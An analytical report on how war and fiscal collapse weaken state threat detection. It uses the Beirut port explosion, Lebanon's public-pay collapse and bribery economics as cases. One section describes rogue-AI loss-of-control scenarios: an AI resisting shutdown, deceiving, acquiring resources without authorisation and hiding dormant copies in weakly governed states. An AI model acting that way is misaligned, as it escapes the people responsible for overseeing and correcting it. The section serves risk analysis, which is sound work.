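# How war and economic collapse weaken a state's ability to detect and stop new threats

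## How a state notices and stops a new threat

Governments learn of dangers mostly through routine administrative work. A customs officer opens a container, a technician tests a sample, or a police station takes a complaint, and someone passes the result to a person with the power to act. War, sanctions, state bankruptcy and rival governments damage different parts of this process. Political scientists study it as state capacity, which here means a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and mainly its ability to notice dangers and act on them. The 2020 explosion in Beirut's port is a good first case because so much of the paperwork survives.

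### The warnings in Beirut's port

In November 2013 a ship called the Rhosus docked in Beirut with about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used as an explosive, and never left. In October 2014 port authorities moved the cargo into hangar 12, a warehouse a few hundred metres from homes, where it stayed until it exploded on 4 August 2020. The blast killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged 77,000 apartments. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) draws on more than 100 documents about the ship and its cargo, which leave little doubt that the state knew about the cargo.

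A customs colonel, Joseph Skaf, told colleagues on 21 February 2014 that the ship was carrying explosive material that threatened public safety. In April, the law firm acting for the ship's captain sent the transport directorate a letter with a 16-page list of past ammonium nitrate disasters. The directorate then wrote to the state's lawyers three times, but each time mentioned only the danger that the ship would sink with its cargo. A judge relied on that account and ordered the ministry to store the cargo somewhere suitable. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2021) shows that the warnings continued after the cargo was unloaded. In October 2014, and again in 2015, 2016 and 2018, Nehme Brax, head of the port's manifest department, wrote of the risk of fire or explosion.

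Between December 2014 and December 2017, customs directors sent at least six letters asking judges to let them sell or re-export the material, and every letter was returned on procedural grounds. One minor fault, according to L'Orient Today's *New HRW report presents evidence of Lebanese authorities' criminal negligence*, was that customs had mailed the letters instead of logging them with the court registrar. Customs kept making the same request in the same way. Five judicial sources told Human Rights Watch that customs had never needed a judge's permission, though one of them was unsure whether a judge first had to lift the court's guardianship over the cargo.

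The army had a chance to intervene in 2016, when customs told it that a test had put the ammonium nitrate's nitrogen content at 34.7 percent. Lebanese law sets the threshold for treating ammonium nitrate as explosive material under army supervision at 33.5 percent. The army replied that it did not need the material, which did not address the question of supervision.

The last round began in September 2019, when, according to confidential sources, Brax told State Security, an agency under the president's defence council, about the material. The agency's investigator recorded a chemist's opinion that ignition would be catastrophic for the port. State Security's report to the president and prime minister on 20 July 2020 described the material as highly explosive but left out that opinion, and the agency's reports focused on the risk of theft. The public prosecutor had meanwhile ordered the port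 to repair the hangar's doors and walls to keep thieves out, and this was the only order that anyone carried out. Workers began the repairs in the first days of August, reportedly without knowing what was inside, and their work may have started the fire.

### How much of the failure predates the financial collapse

The state's bankruptcy does not explain most of this failure, because Lebanon's economy crashed only in the months around the mass protests of October 2019. By that October, five years and eight months had passed since Skaf's warning, and the explosion was less than a year away. Brax's written warnings, the six letters to the judges and the exchange with the army all came before the crash. So did the loss of the port's main cargo scanner, which broke in April 2019 and which nobody replaced, reportedly because of a quarrel over who would get the contract.

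The older cause was who ran the port. *Timebomb at the Port*, by the Lebanon scholar Reinoud Leenders for the Arab Reform Initiative, traces it to the end of the civil war, when a private company's concession expired and the political factions could not agree on a successor. In 1993 they set up a temporary committee with seats for each of them, and it was still running the port in 2020. The state's auditors overlooked the port because it did not appear on their inventory of agencies. The transport ministry supervised it but lacked the authority to control it. Judges were unsure what kind of body it was and tended to declare that they lacked jurisdiction.

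Lebanon's economic collapse may have weakened the government's response in the final weeks before the Beirut port explosion. Prime Minister Hassan Diab first heard of the ammonium nitrate by telephone on 3 June 2020. Human Rights Watch quotes him as saying, "I then forgot about it, and nobody followed up. There are disasters every day." He also confirms receiving State Security's written report on 22 July, thirteen days before the blast. But even if the crisis overwhelmed the leadership, that would explain only the last two months of six years of inaction.

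Nobody has been punished yet. Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026) reports that a senior judge has promised an indictment before the end of the year. MTV Lebanon's *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء*, from 4 December 2026, reports that it may slip into early 2027 and names the accused, who include Brax and Joseph Naddaf, the State Security officer who investigated the hangar. Whatever the courts decide about their conduct, other officials could draw the unhelpful lesson that a written warning also proves its author knew of the danger.

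### Inability, unwillingness and residual capacity

Lebanon may have been unable to remove the danger, or its officials may just not have done it. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, distinguish these possibilities because anyone who judges a state's capacity by its results will mistake a decision not to use power for a lack of it. They divide capacity into the ability to raise revenue, the ability to use force, and administrative ability, which includes competent officials, record keeping, monitoring and coordination. Noticing danger depends mostly on administrative ability. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, in *The Lay of the Land*, study the narrower concept of information capacity, a state's ability to collect and process information about its territory and population. Their indicators are a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks.

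Officials in Beirut knew about the ammonium nitrate at the port, so the case fits better with a definition of capacity based on results. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. In Beirut, a judge ordered suitable storage for the ammonium nitrate, but it was put in hangar 12, which was unsuitable.

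At least some of the failure was neglect rather than inability, since drawing up a fire plan or moving the flammable goods out of hangar 12 did not require the means to store or destroy the ammonium nitrate there. It is less clear whether the army could have removed the ammonium nitrate itself. Human Rights Watch infers that it could have, because after the explosion the army removed and safely destroyed dangerous material at the port, including 4,350 kilograms of ammonium nitrate. But hangar 12 had held about 600 times that amount, and the former army commander, Jean Kahwaji, maintains that the army could neither store nor destroy it.

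Blaming a state's failure on low capacity can also be circular. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* discusses the claim that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan in 2006 because the state had low capacity. If "capacity" means the capacity to prevent insurgencies, the claim is true but explains nothing. The same problem arises in saying that Lebanon failed to remove the cargo because its capacity was low. Researchers can avoid it by examining the parts of the system separately, and where possible before the disaster, with questions such as whether the scanner works, how many chemists are on the payroll, and who must sign for a cargo's release. This also shows the state's residual capacity, meaning what it can still do after being damaged. In the summer of 2020, Lebanon could still run an investigation, consult a chemist and get a report to the president.

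### The detection chain

Between an event and a response lie five steps, which together make up the detection chain.

| Step | What has to happen | Who usually does it | In Beirut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A person or instrument registers a trace of the event | Laboratories, clinics, customs posts, police stations, network sensors | Inspectors and customs noted the cargo in 2014 |
| Recognise | Someone sees that the trace means danger | Laboratory scientists, intelligence analysts, the national CERT | Skaf and Brax saw it; a test confirmed it by 2016 |
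| Report | The finding reaches a body with the power to respond | Intelligence services, regulators, the national CERT | Letters omitted the explosion risk or took the wrong route |
| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | Ministers, regulators, judges | Judges and the army declined; the prosecutor chose repairs |
| Act | Staff carry the response out | Police, armed forces, health teams, network operators | Workers mended the hangar |

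A national CERT (computer emergency response team) receives and handles reports of cyber incidents for a country. It does for computer intrusions roughly what a public health laboratory does for infections.

The chance of stopping a threat is the product of the chances at each step:

P(stop) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. The formula therefore holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as a response has to pass through all five.

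Suppose each of the five steps works nine times in ten. The state then stops 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the threats it meets. If each step works only six times in ten, it stops 8%. If a donor then brings one step back to nine in ten, say by equipping a first-rate laboratory, the state still stops only 12%. Each such repair multiplies the total by one and a half, so the first adds about 4 percentage points, while the last adds about 20, raising the total from 39% to 59%. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any actual country, but with any numbers, the overall success rate cannot exceed that of the weakest step. A better chemist would have made no difference in Beirut, because officials already knew the port held ammonium nitrate and failed to remove it.

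Sending a warning through several channels is little better than using one if they are all blocked at the same desk. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. Beirut's officials made at least ten attempts, counting Brax's four warnings and the six letters, but these were far from independent. The letters had the same procedural fault and received the same answer.

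Delays add up at each step of a response. Detection delay is the time from the start of an event until a responsible authority learns of it, and deciding and acting take further time. In State Security's inquiry, about four months passed between the first tip and the order to investigate, another four before the investigator had findings, and more than seven weeks before a written report went to the president and prime minister. No single wait used up the available time, but together they left only fifteen days of it. The ammonium nitrate sat in its hangar for nearly six years, whereas an epidemic or a computer intrusion can do its damage before even a much faster state responds.

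### Why novel threats suffer first

A novel threat is a danger for which the authorities have no known signature, case definition or routine. Ammonium nitrate was a known danger, with a legal threshold, a standard test and an agency legally responsible for it, but the state still failed to deal with it.

A clerk or a piece of software can recognize a known threat by matching it against a list. Lists survive hard times fairly well because they are easy to copy and a replacement can learn to use one in a week. A new threat matches no entry, so someone has to notice that it is odd, have the training to tell a real oddity from a faulty reading, and have time to investigate. Skilled people are often the ones who can find work abroad, and the remaining staff lose their spare time covering for those who left. A weakened service may therefore keep counting familiar cases fairly well when it has almost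 stopped finding unfamiliar ones. If stopping a threat takes five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, the overall chance is 0.59, but it falls to 0.20 if the chance of recognition drops to 0.3. The later steps suffer too, because there is no form for reporting a new threat and no office is clearly responsible for it.

This is an inference from how the work gets done, and there are two objections to it. People talk about strange events, and officials sometimes stop paying attention to a familiar warning, as may have happened with Brax's. But that talk helps only if someone is collecting it.

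### Which shock hits which step

Fighting should do most harm to the first and last steps, recording and acting. It wrecks laboratories and cuts power and telephone lines, so nobody records the event, and it closes off territory, so nobody can act there. A fiscal collapse harms recognition most, because wages lose their value, as they did in Lebanon, and specialists leave. It also disrupts reporting by tempting unpaid officials to take bribes to stay silent. Under sanctions, a laboratory or a national CERT may lose access to the equipment, software or updates it needs to record and recognise threats. Where rival authorities each claim to be the government, reporting and deciding suffer because an official with an alarming finding has either two ministries to send it to or none.

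These are expectations, and a country at war often suffers several of the shocks at once. Beirut's port gives some support to the last pairing. Lebanon had a single government, but factions had divided the port among themselves, and reporting and deciding failed even though the first two steps worked.

### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It becomes a rogue AI when it acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Loss of control is more severe. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a broader definition, which requires only that the human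 operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. A system that had escaped its operator, but that a data centre's owner could still easily switch off, would meet only the institute's definition. This report uses the stricter definition.

An AI system could run on computers in a country without a working government. Gruetzemacher observes that an incident may begin in one state while the system entrenches itself across many, and that stopping it would then require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Copies could lie dormant on scattered devices and restart once emergency measures ended. Such a copy might go unnoticed in a country whose detection chain has broken. This possibility makes weak states worth considering, but it isn't evidence that any AI system would seek them out.

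For most authorities, a rogue AI would also be about as novel as a threat can be, with no counterpart to the 33.5 percent line in Lebanese law. The institute proposes seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, but the company running the system would see most of these first, and a customs service or police force would hardly see them at all. Gruetzemacher does not cover detection and holds that response should work even where detection works badly. That may be right for automatic cut-offs installed in advance, but the formula applies to measures that somebody has to order, because officials will not order them if they have not heard about the threat.

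## Collapsed pay and the loss of skilled staff in Lebanon and beyond

Lebanon's government lost specialists without dismissing them, because the currency collapsed and their salaries lost most of their value. Sam Heller recounts in The Century Foundation's *Adopt a Ministry* that the banks closed in October 2019 and denied depositors their savings, and that the government defaulted on its dollar debt in March 2020. Public employees were paid in Lebanese pounds. Lebanon Businessnews' *Public sector payroll two thirds below 2019* gives the average price of a dollar as 1,629 pounds in 2019 and 89,687 in 2024, so a salary that stayed the same in pounds lost about 98 percent of its dollar value. Lebanon imports much of what it consumes, so prices rose with the dollar.

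### How far pay fell

*Paying the Price* (Zoughaib, Atallah and Zoghaib, 2025), a study for the Lebanese think tank The Policy Initiative, gives the fullest account of the payroll. It divides the state's total spending on personnel by the roughly 300,000 people the state pays. The average fell from about $19,000 a year in 2019 to $2,000 in 2021, then rose to $2,440 in 2022 and $5,300 in 2024. This is not a typical wage, because the spending includes pensions and benefits and the 300,000 people include retirees. Individual cases show a similar drop. *Lebanon's crisis leaves bureaucracy crippled*, by Sakr, quotes a Labour Ministry employee in September 2021 whose salary after 23 years of service was worth less than $110.

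The government responded with temporary allowances and left the salary scale unchanged. Zoughaib and colleagues list 14 decrees granting these allowances up to September 2024. By May 2024, the basic salary made up only 7 percent of an employee's compensation, down from 94 percent in 2019. Overtime and performance bonuses depend on the basic salary, so a department had almost nothing extra to offer an engineer it could not replace.

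### From absence to departure

For many employees, going to work soon cost more than staying at home. The World Bank's *Lebanon: A Systematic Country Diagnostic* (2024) puts the price of 20 litres of petrol at about 28,000 pounds in January 2021 and 1,172,000 in February 2023. The daily transport allowance was then 95,000 pounds, enough for about 1.6 litres.

By September 2021 most government offices were opening only one day a week, partly because of a strike and partly because staff could not find or afford fuel. Even on that day, according to Sakr, the power failed, the printers ran out of ink, and sometimes the only employee with authority to sign a paper was absent. In July 2022 the government introduced an allowance for employees who attended at least three days a week. It seems to have had little effect, since two years later the World Bank found that most of the remaining staff still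 came in only once a week. Court staff were also coming in once a week, after a strike by many judges and judicial employees that had lasted from late summer 2022 to January 2023.

Opening offices only one day a week can delay a warning by weeks. Suppose a report has to pass through five such offices, and each sends it on too late for the next to deal with it that day. The report waits an average of three and a half days for the first office and a week for each of the other four, or about a month in all. If the offices opened every working day, it would take about a week. Real delays were roughly this long. An architect told Sakr that a construction licence, which used to take less than a month, could now take three or four.

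An office could have everyone come in on Wednesday so that colleagues can consult each other, but then nobody would be watching on the other days. It could instead stagger attendance to keep somebody at a desk all week, though the person who notices something odd might then have no colleague there to consult.

Some employees took second jobs, and others took unpaid leave to look for something better. To keep soldiers from deserting, the army formally allowed them to take second jobs that were neither illegal nor "degrading". In L'Orient Today's *Lebanon’s civil servants are leaving in droves. They won't be replaced soon*, an employee of the Interior Ministry's civil registry said colleagues reacted to each departure with "good for you, hopefully, I'm next".

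The state did not replace most of those who left, because parliament had frozen public hiring in 2017, two years before the crash, to offset the cost of a pay rise. Inspectors counted 1,460 illegal hires in the first two years of the freeze, many of them presumably favours. But the registry had received no new employees in five years. When someone there retired, a slightly younger colleague took over who was usually only a few years from retirement too.

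### How many people are left

Of the 300,000 people on the state payroll, Zoughaib and colleagues count about 15,500 in the core administration, fewer than 8,000 of them full time. Most of the rest are soldiers, police, teachers and pensioners. The state allocated about $42 million to the core administration in 2024, roughly 1 percent of its budget.

Vacancy figures look even worse, but they are easy to misread. A survey by the Civil Service Board, which runs recruitment, found just under 20,000 of 28,100 established posts empty. *Facts and Figures about the Civil Service in Lebanon* (2023), a briefing from the Institut des Finances, the Finance Ministry's training institute, breaks the vacancies down by grade. In the top grade, which includes directors general, 23 percent of posts were vacant, compared with 70 percent in the grade below. A junior official's warning might therefore reach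 a director general without anyone in between to judge whether it was serious.

But about half of all civil service posts were already vacant after the civil war, so the crisis did not cause all of the 70 percent. Some of these jobs are also useless. Lamia Moubayed, who heads the institute, calls many of the vacancies a "non-issue" because the post involves paper record keeping or someone is doing the work without the title. The Civil Service Board recommended abolishing about 7,100 posts, and even the head of the employees' union wants staff moved to where the state needs them before it hires again.

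The stronger evidence comes from particular offices that do important work. The World Bank reports that only two of seven positions were still filled in the Finance Ministry department that analyses the economy and public finances. Nine people remained in the budget department, and the value added tax unit had lost half its staff. The water authority for Beirut and Mount Lebanon had 300 employees but needed an estimated 1,100, and its director told L'Orient Today that it was short of engineers and experienced people. Its highest salaries were $100 to $150 a month.

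There is no reliable national total of departures. The government has no up-to-date record of who worked for it before the crisis, and 43 bodies, including the security forces, did not answer the Civil Service Board's survey. The state therefore cannot identify which skills it is missing, which is itself a basic loss of capacity.

### Which agencies recovered

By 2024 the state was spending more on its staff again, but very unevenly. Zoughaib and colleagues compared the personnel budgets of 133 departments in 2019 and 2024. The army's had grown elevenfold and the customs administration's fifteenfold, while those of oversight, judicial and administrative bodies had grown less.

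These multiples must be in Lebanese pounds, because in dollars the state's total personnel budget had fallen to 28 percent of its 2019 level. The dollar's price in pounds rose about 55-fold between the two years, so dividing each multiple by 55 gives a rough estimate of that budget's dollar value relative to 2019.

| Body or group of bodies | Growth in pounds, 2019 to 2024 | Approximate share of 2019 dollar value |
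|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic missions abroad | 47-fold | 85% |
| Customs administration | 15-fold | 27% |
| Land registry | 14-fold | 25% |
| Army | 11-fold | 20% |
| Courts and other judicial bodies | 7-fold | 13% |
| Oversight bodies | 4-fold | 7% |
| Central public health laboratory | 3-fold | 5% |
| Administrative and civil service bodies | 2-fold | 4% |

The shares understate actual pay because the government put about 40 percent of the 2024 personnel budget into reserves, up from 1 percent in 2019, which it could distribute without parliament's scrutiny. If it had distributed them in proportion to the other budget lines, the army's allocation would have been about a third of its 2019 value and the oversight bodies' about 12 percent. The published budget lines do not show whether the reserves narrowed or widened the gap between the army and the oversight bodies.

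Personnel budgets depend on staff numbers as well as pay. Civil Defence's personnel budget grew 34-fold, largely because a 2024 law turned its volunteers into salaried employees. An agency whose experts have left needs less money for salaries, so slow budget growth may result from departures as well as cause them.

Even with these reservations, the order of the table matters for detection. Soldiers and police can cordon off a building or seize a shipment, but they usually depend on someone else to tell them which one. That may be a laboratory technician, an auditor or a ministry official who notices that the figures look wrong. Judges then have to authorise much of what the police do. Lebanon spent more on preserving the forces that act on a threat than on preserving the people who recognise it and decide how to respond. The army was weakened too, with its budget at perhaps a fifth to a third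 of its former value, but it was in better shape than the institutions that might have identified threats for it.

Customs complicates this argument because its officers are among the first to record anything that enters the country, and its budget grew faster than the army's. The study attributes this growth to the revenue customs brings in. Officers whose agency is valued for collecting duties may check a cargo's declared price more carefully than its dangers, though nobody seems to have tested this. Customs findings also achieve little if the courts do not act on them, as happened at Beirut's port.

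### What foreign salary support did

Foreign governments widened the imbalance in some places and kept essential services running in others. By June 2023 a soldier's monthly pay had dropped from $800 before the crisis to around $50, according to L'Orient Today's *More than 70000 military personnel to receive 100 a month*. Qatar had begun paying soldiers $100 a month in August 2022. The United States followed with a scheme that gave more than 70,000 soldiers $100 a month for six months. UNDP's *The U.S. and the UN Announce beginning of Implementation of Livelihood Support* (2023) values the scheme at $55.5 million. One stipend was worth twice a soldier's salary, but the two together were still less than a fifth of the old pay. The United States also funded a smaller, $16.5 million scheme for the police.

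Foreign support for pay had its clearest effect in the schools. Public school teachers went on strike in January 2023 and returned in March, after Britain agreed to redirect grant money into dollar allowances for them. An earlier scheme had tied teachers' payments to attendance. The effect on the army is harder to prove. The army held together, and diplomats whom Heller interviewed called the support essential, but there is no comparable army that went without it to compare it with.

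Clerks, municipal staff and other junior civil servants received little or nothing. Ministries looked for their own donors, and staff supplemented their pay with daily allowances from foreign projects and training workshops. The World Bank found that these separate arrangements demotivated employees, who felt that others were getting more. The allowances could also reward officials for leaving their desks to attend workshops.

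Some aid reached state oversight bodies. U4 Helpdesk's *Mitigating corruption in the reconstruction of Lebanon* (2025) notes that certain donors channel their money outside the government but still invest in its oversight institutions, and a British-funded organisation helped the Central Inspection, which supervises the civil service, launch a digital platform in 2020. But the platform needs staff to run it. When Lebanon filled gaps in its administration with donor-funded contractors after the civil war, they often failed to pass on what they knew, according to the Institut des Finances.

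Support for the army continues. UNDP's *Support to the Livelihood "Ecosystem" of the LAF* describes a $120 million programme, with European donors, that runs from December 2024 to March 2027.

### Who leaves first, and what they take with them

When pay collapses, workers with better options elsewhere are the most likely to leave. The head of Lebanon's public employees' union told L'Orient Today that the state was losing "the people who are able to leave", especially the young. The Institut des Finances reports that the most talented go, and it disputes the idea that their exit helps the state by cutting the wage bill. The pattern extends beyond the civil service. Heller cites an estimate that 40 percent of doctors and 30 percent of nurses have left Lebanon. Arab News' *Can Lebanon prevent losing another generation to conflict and despair?* cites a 2024 survey in which young and college-educated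 Lebanese were increasingly inclined to leave.

When a network engineer leaves a ministry for a foreign employer, the ministry loses skills that work anywhere, such as configuring a firewall, and also local knowledge that is useless abroad. The engineer knew which alarms were always false, why an old server had no password, and whom to phone at the state telecom company on a Sunday. Few offices write such things down, partly because the people who know them seldom need to look them up. A successor can learn to configure the firewall from a manual but has to rediscover the rest. Until then, the successor does not know what normal activity looks like, which makes a new threat much harder to recognise.

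The fewer people who understand a system, the greater the risk that all of them will leave. If each has a 40 percent chance of leaving (the figure for Lebanese doctors), the chance of losing everyone is 40 percent with one such person, 16 percent with two, and about 6 percent with three. These figures assume that each person decides independently. The true risk for a team of three is higher, because colleagues share the same collapsed salary scale and each departure adds to the work of those who stay.

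A computer system may run for years after its last expert has left, and users may notice nothing until something breaks, an update fails or an intruder gets in. The World Bank found a similar problem in Lebanon's government computing, where the loss of key staff and lapses in essential maintenance had increased security vulnerabilities. Most government data centres were rudimentary, and often the only backups were paper files. The Bank gives no count of the specialists who left or of any intrusions that followed, so the link between departures and weaker security rests on the judgement of the Bank's own experts.

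### Russia and Syria

Russia's loss of technology workers after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is better measured, because much of programmers' activity is visible online. In *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs tracked very active software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had listed a Russian location in February 2021. By November 2022, 11.1 percent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers from comparable countries in the region. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location, so the share who left may be higher. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed and more central to the network of collaboration. Counting only how many people left would therefore understate Russia's loss, and the same is probably true of Lebanon's ministries.

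Physicians for Human Rights estimated in 2015 that about 15,000 doctors had left Syria, around half of the pre-war total. Lebanon's 40 percent is not far below that, even though most of its doctors left because of economic collapse, while Syria's were fleeing a war in which hospitals were targets.

All three figures are for professions that work largely outside government offices, and none measures how well a state could still detect threats. They also don't isolate the effect of sanctions. Russia and Syria were both under heavy sanctions, but Russians also left to avoid conscription and political repression. Unlike Lebanon's government, Russia's could still pay competitive salaries to the specialists it most wanted to keep. Losing one developer in nine or ten does less damage if the state can outbid private firms for the rest.

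### Whether emigrants make up for their absence

Remittances from emigrants go to households. They may help families buy medicine, but they do not fund nurses' salaries, and the Lebanese state collected only 6.6 percent of GDP in revenue in 2021. Some economists still see emigration as a fair trade for a poor country because of the money emigrants send home. Lebanon received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2022, equal to 31.7 percent of its GDP, the second-highest ratio in the world. The Century Foundation attributes this ratio more to the collapse of GDP than to growth in remittances, which had already averaged $6.5 billion a year from 2012 to 2021. The new wave of emigrants had added little to the total by 2022.

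Private donations sometimes reach public bodies, but they are better suited to buying equipment than to keeping staff employed to maintain it. A wealthy expatriate promised to pay Foreign Ministry staff $100 a month for six months. In 2009, private donors bought Lebanon firefighting helicopters, but successive governments did not pay for their upkeep, and the aircraft were unusable when wildfires spread in October 2019.

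A more serious objection is that skilled staff who leave can still help from abroad. A former official can answer questions by telephone, and a programmer can repair a system remotely. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 technology specialists, roughly a tenth of those in the industry, were abroad and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. He had an interest in making the loss look small, but the claim is plausible for software. Remote help is much less useful for detecting new threats, because someone on site has to notice an unusual reading and decide it is worth a call. A ministry may also have good reasons to refuse a former employee access to its networks.

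Emigrants can also return better trained. But to work in Lebanon's civil service, they would need a vacant post that the state was allowed to fill and a salary they could live on. The water authority's director did not expect anyone to join, even if hiring resumed, unless pay rose first.

### The strikes of 2026

The government has started to address the first of those obstacles. Lebanon Businessnews' *OMSAR starts five-year reform project of public sector* describes a plan launched in 2025 that includes new hiring, retraining and layoffs. Fadi Makki, the minister in charge, put the workforce at around 8,000, with more than 70 percent of posts vacant, and called this an opportunity for reform. He has a point, because a mostly empty office is easier to redesign, but training recruits there is also harder.

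Public employees' pay remains in dispute. On 10 August 2026, Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel, reported a strike against a cabinet decree to pay public employees' arrears in instalments. In late September, Libnanews' *Colère sociale* (2026) put a family's essential costs at $1,400 to $1,500 a month, more than twice the average income. On 29 September, the transport unions suspended a planned general strike, but public employees did not suspend theirs, according to L'Orient Today's *Transport unions call off strike, public sector employees hold* (2026).

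A strike on 19 November showed, on a small scale, which functions the state protects. Daily Beirut's *Sidon Strike Disrupts Services Except Cadastre* (2026) reports that employees in Sidon's government complex came to their offices and did some internal work but refused to accept the public's paperwork. The land registry, one of the revenue-earning departments whose personnel budgets had recovered most, stayed open on orders from its head office. An office that takes no paperwork from the public also takes no complaints or tips, so even such a short strike closes one of the cheapest ways for a state to hear about something unusual.

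Seven years after the banks shut, the employees' league called another general strike in every ministry for 27 November. Tayyar, the website of the Free Patriotic Movement party, lists the league's demands as a fair salary scale, a higher transport allowance, and that temporary increases be made part of basic pay. Libnanews' *Liban : les agents de l’administration publique appelés à la grève ce vendredi* (2026) reported that morning that there was no count yet of closed counters.

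## Bribery of unpaid officials

An official whose salary has collapsed can strike or leave, as many did in Lebanon, or can stay and take bribes for things the job controls, such as a stamp, an inspection or an entry in a register. The standard economic account of when taking bribes pays dates back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974).

### The bribe threshold

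Suppose an official earns w a year, could earn v in another job, and is offered a bribe b. With probability p someone discovers the bribe, and the official loses both it and the job and has to live on v. Otherwise the official keeps the salary and the bribe. An official who cares only about expected income is indifferent between refusing and accepting when

w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

Solving for b gives the threshold above which taking the bribe pays:

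b > [p/(1 − p)] × (w − v)

Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025) set out this one-year version in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* For someone who takes many small bribes, b is the year's total and p is the chance of getting caught at some point in the year.

Lebanon's average payroll cost per person, which fell from about $19,000 in 2019 to about $2,000 in 2021, gives a sense of scale. The other numbers here (v = $1,500 and the two values of p) are only illustrations.

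| Yearly pay | Threshold if p = 0.1 | Threshold if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | about $1,940 | about $357 |
| $2,000 | about $56 | about $10 |

Pay falls by about 90 percent between the two rows, but the threshold falls by 97 percent because it depends on the gap between the salary and what the official could earn elsewhere. Failing supervision then cuts it to a fifth of that. If the outside job pays more than the post, the threshold is negative and dismissal is no punishment. Most officials would then leave, so some of those who stay may be there for the bribes.

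An unpaid post can still be worth keeping for the same reason. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) compared official records with household reports from an Indian public works scheme after the workers' legal wage rose, which gave officials more to steal. Officials seem to have held back to protect their future takings, which reduced the effect of the wage rise on theft by about 64 percent. In the model, these future takings count as salary. If an official on $2,000 expects to collect another $3,000 by keeping the job, the threshold at p = 0.1 rises from $56 to about $389. Such an official might refuse a large, conspicuous bribe to protect a steady income from small ones, though that income may itself come from waiving checks.

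### What the studies of pay found

The cross-country evidence is suggestive but weak. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002), in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, compared civil service pay with manufacturing wages in developing countries. An increase of one to two points in relative pay was associated with a one-point improvement on a 0-to-6 corruption index. Ending corruption through pay alone would require civil service salaries three to seven times the manufacturing wage.

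The causation could also run the other way. Corruption drains the budgets that pay salaries, and some governments may keep pay low to maintain a corrupt bureaucracy. Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2021), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, tried to address this by following countries over time and comparing public employees with similar private ones. On average, they found that pay had no effect on corruption. Higher pay seemed to reduce corruption where public salaries were fairly equal and increase it where they were very unequal. Both studies measure perceived corruption, which may differ from the actual level.

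U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008) describes purchasing managers at 33 public hospitals in Buenos Aires who earned about $1,295 a month, some $375 more than they could expect elsewhere. If the fear of losing that premium had kept them honest, hospitals whose managers had larger premiums should have paid less for the same supplies, but researchers found no such relationship. The city did not dismiss, discipline or even investigate any purchasing manager while it was collecting the price data, so p was zero, which makes the threshold zero at any salary.

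*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studies a crackdown in Buenos Aires's public hospitals in 1996 and 1997. The prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then partly recovered but stayed 10 percent below their old level. Managers' pay made no difference in the first phase, when they could expect the heaviest auditing. In the last phase, when auditing was at an intermediate level, 10 percent higher pay was associated with prices more than 2 percent lower. The model predicts this pattern because hardly any bribe is worth taking, whatever the salary, when officials are almost certain to be caught. Prices are only an indirect measure of corruption, since careless buyers also overpay.

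Bris and colleagues studied records of actual cases from 90 Hong Kong government departments between 1974 and 2019. A 10 percent rise in a department's average pay preceded a 4 to 5 percent fall in the total value of bribes and a 10 to 18 percent fall in convictions. This relationship did not hold around the handover to China in 1997, when enforcement had not changed but the public was unsure whether it would last. If expectations matter that much, enforcement in a state near collapse could stop deterring bribery even before the state loses any inspectors.

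None of these studies covers a collapse in pay. The closest is Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut's *The impact of an unexpected wage cut on corruption* (2014). In 2010 Romania unexpectedly cut the pay of all public employees by 25 percent, shortly before an important school exam. Exam results then improved in public schools relative to private ones, where staff had not lost pay, and the study attributes the difference to corruption among public educators. The loss of pay in Lebanon was several times larger, but the Romanian effect cannot simply be scaled up to match it.

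### Why higher pay went with larger bribes in Ghana

Ghana doubled the salaries of its police in July 2010, partly to stop them taking bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang tested the effect with records from 2,147 truck trips between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, in Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down each stop, how long it lasted and what they paid. Ghana's customs officers and officials in Burkina Faso, whose pay had not doubled, served as comparisons.

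After the pay rise, Ghanaian police spent 19 percent longer getting each bribe, and the average bribe value per stop rose by 25 to 28 percent, or about 25 cents. They let 19 percent of trucks pass without paying, up from 10 percent, but they also stopped trucks more often, so the number of bribes per trip did not change. According to the study, bribe values may already have been rising before the reform, but even then the higher pay did not reduce bribery.

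Larger bribes alone are consistent with the model. The threshold is a minimum, and an officer with more to lose may refuse small sums and ask for more when taking the risk. Bris and colleagues derive the prediction that bribes become larger but fewer as pay rises. In Ghana they became larger but not fewer, and the model does not explain well why officers spent more time arguing. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that the raise changed what officers thought a person of their standing should earn. They credit the idea to an Accra taxi driver named Kofi, who told them that the police had become "more important" people and now needed an important person's income.

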